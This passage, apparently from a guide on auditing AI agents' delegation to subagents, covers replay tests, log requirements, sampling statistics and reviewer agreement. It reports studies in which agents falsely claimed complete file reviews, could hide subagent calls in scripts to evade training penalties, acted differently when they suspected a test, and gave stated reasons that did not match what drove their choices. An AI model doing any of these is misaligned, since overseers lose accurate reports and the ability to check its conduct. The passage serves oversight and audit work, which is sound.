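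The final scores matched throughout, so checking only the results would have missed the fault. An auditor should compare at least one unchanged replay with the original run, step by step. *RippleCP* (2026) has a related limitation, because its saved states omit running programs and open tool sessions. When a pair of runs gives unstable results, it repeats the pair instead of discarding it.

Replaying every delegation would take a lot of compute. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) replays each action with a known probability and uses that probability to correct its estimates. Suppose a small model sorts 1,000 delegations into 200 that look needless and 800 that look justified. The auditor replays a random half of the first group and finds 60 needless, then replays a random tenth of the second and finds 4. The estimated total is 60/0.5 + 4/0.1 = 160, or 16% of delegations.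 Dividing the 64 needless delegations found by the 180 replays would give 36%, which is too high because the auditor replayed a larger share of the suspicious group.

Teams that already have subagents can use Anthropic's migration kit as a ready-made replay test. To look for under-delegation, the auditor can reverse the replay and give a subagent jobs that the main agent did alone.

### Why the agent's own report isn't enough

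Reviewing logs from real use covers jobs that nobody thought to test. Reviewers need the record of what the agent did, because its final report is often wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* measured this with five jobs that required an agent to review between 100 and 519 files. A file counted as opened if at least one line unique to it reached the agent or a subagent.

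In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unopened files. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 mathematical proofs after opening one. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

The researchers also ran 1,200 reviews in which they either required or prohibited subagents.

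| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Requiring the agent to use subagents reduced misleading reviews from 276 to 183, because more reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, the agent was less likely to disclose that. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

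Every set of files fit in the models' context windows, so an auditor who judged by size alone would have called the subagents unnecessary, even though they found many more defects. The experiment did not test a script that opened each file and sent it to a model. Such a script would have covered every file by design, and it might have found as many defects while leaving far fewer decisions to a model.

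### What a log must hold

To judge a delegation afterwards, a reviewer needs more than the conversation.

| Log entry | What the reviewer can find with it |
|---|---|
| The agent's reason for delegating, written beforehand | Delegations whose stated purpose doesn't match the work |
| The other means it considered | Scripts that it rejected for a poor reason or never considered |
| The permissions the harness gave the subagent | Delegations that widened access |
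| Every model call, including those made inside scripts | "Scripts" that leave the decisions to a model |
| Programs and scheduled jobs still running at the end | Work that continues after the job is over |
| The harness version and its standing instructions | Choices that came from the product, not the model |

The agent has to supply the first two entries, but the harness should record the rest, since an agent that misreports its reading may misreport other things. Recording calls inside scripts matters most when training has penalised subagents, because the agent may have learned to avoid the penalty by hiding subagent calls in scripts.

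Existing log collections only partly meet these needs. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions with tool calls, token use and, for some agents, subagent transcripts. The developers volunteered their sessions, so they may not be typical users. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of sessions on GitHub, nearly all from one agent. According to *AgentLogs*, another collection, TraceLab, removes the prompts, tool inputs and agent output, which would make this kind of audit impossible.

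Plans are often missing too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' plans and reports with their actions in an earlier release of SWE-chat, where only 1,211 of 5,851 sessions used the tools that record a structured task list. A firm that wants to know which options its agent considered will probably have to require the agent to write them down.

### How much a clean sample proves

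Suppose reviewers examine 300 delegations chosen at random from a firm's logs and find none needless. If the true share of needless delegations is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 1%. When reviewers find no needless delegations in a sample of n, the upper limit on the true share is about 3/n, so showing that the share is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 delegations with none needless. If the reviewers find three needless delegations among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

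The limit assumes that reviewers judge correctly. If they recognise only half of all needless delegations, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the share is below about 2%. The limit also assumes that the delegations are independent. If all 300 come from 30 jobs, and the ten in each job are either all needless or all justified, the sample counts as only 30 observations and the limit is about 10%.

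This figure is a share of delegations, whereas the over-delegation rate is a share of the jobs that need no subagent. Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs, of which 9,000 need no subagent, and delegates 1,000. If 1% of those delegations are needless, the over-delegation rate is 10/9,000, or about 0.1%. A sample of delegations also can't reveal under-delegation, so the firm needs a second random sample from the jobs its agent did without a subagent.

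### Reviewers who disagree

Two competent reviewers may disagree about the simplest adequate means. An independent rater who classified 150 of the tools in the study by Parkinson and colleagues agreed with the existing labels 82% of the time (a kappa of 0.70). In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the rater chose "administer" where the label was "write". This consistent difference suggests that the written definitions need a clearer boundary between the two, a problem that is easier to fix than scattered errors.

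Reviewers judging an agent's decision to delegate can start with narrow questions, such as whether someone could have written down the steps beforehand. The grading guide in *SwarmBench* (2026) has other useful questions, including whether the task's structure justifies the number of helpers and whether the helpers' responsibilities overlap. Two people should answer the questions separately, without knowing which model they are judging.

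The firm can then report the disagreement instead of averaging the reviewers' results. If both reviewers call 9 of 300 delegations needless and they disagree on another 24, the share of needless delegations in the sample is between 3% and 11%. Replaying the 24 disputed cases will settle many of them. Asking the same model to judge again is less useful, because its verdicts can be consistent and still wrong. In the overclaiming study, the judge model gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of incomplete reviews.

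### Reasons the agent gives

The reason an agent writes in the log may not be what drove its choice. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents recognised a failing source's results as useless at least 97% of the time but kept searching. Even after five such judgements in a row in their own reasoning, all but one of the models rarely stopped searching to answer, doing so on at most 0.4% of questions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that some factors that strongly affected models' decisions never appeared in their explanations.

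An auditor can test an agent's stated reason for delegating by changing the circumstance it cites. If the agent says it delegated because 800 pages wouldn't fit in its context window, the auditor can give it the same job with 10 pages. If it still delegates, the number of pages was probably not the real reason.

The auditor can also test whether irrelevant wording changes the agent's choice. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) compares how often an agent calls a tool on the same question with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a line associated with Python code. For the date conversion, the auditor could ask the agent to "research the date formats and make them consistent" in half the runs and to "make the date formats consistent" in the rest. If the agent delegates in 40% of the runs that mention research and 5% of those that don't, the wording accounts for the difference of 35 percentage points.

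### Models that suspect a test

An agent may choose the simpler means only when its task looks like a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that a detector identified at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests but flagged only 5.4% of real conversations. Simulations built to resemble real use were much harder to distinguish from it, with signs of suspicion at most 2.6 times as common.

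*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, so a model's silence about being tested isn't reassuring. This is more of a concern now that the UK AI Security Institute has found that models are getting harder to monitor.

A model may suspect it is being tested because of the task or because of the test environment. To separate the two causes, the institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from its staff's real use of Claude Code and ran them in a test environment. The task is less likely to raise suspicion in a test of delegation than in tests of most dangerous behaviour, because converting dates is an ordinary request. The environment is the larger problem, and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reduces it by running the model inside its real harness. The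 firm could run its agent in a full copy of its website, using requests from its own logs.

The firm can then compare the agent's choices in tests with those in real use. If the agent delegates 5% of date conversions in tests and 20% of similar ones in the logs, the firm should rely on the logs and find out what differs between the tests and real use. Replaying real delegations also helps, since the agent made the original choices during ordinary work.
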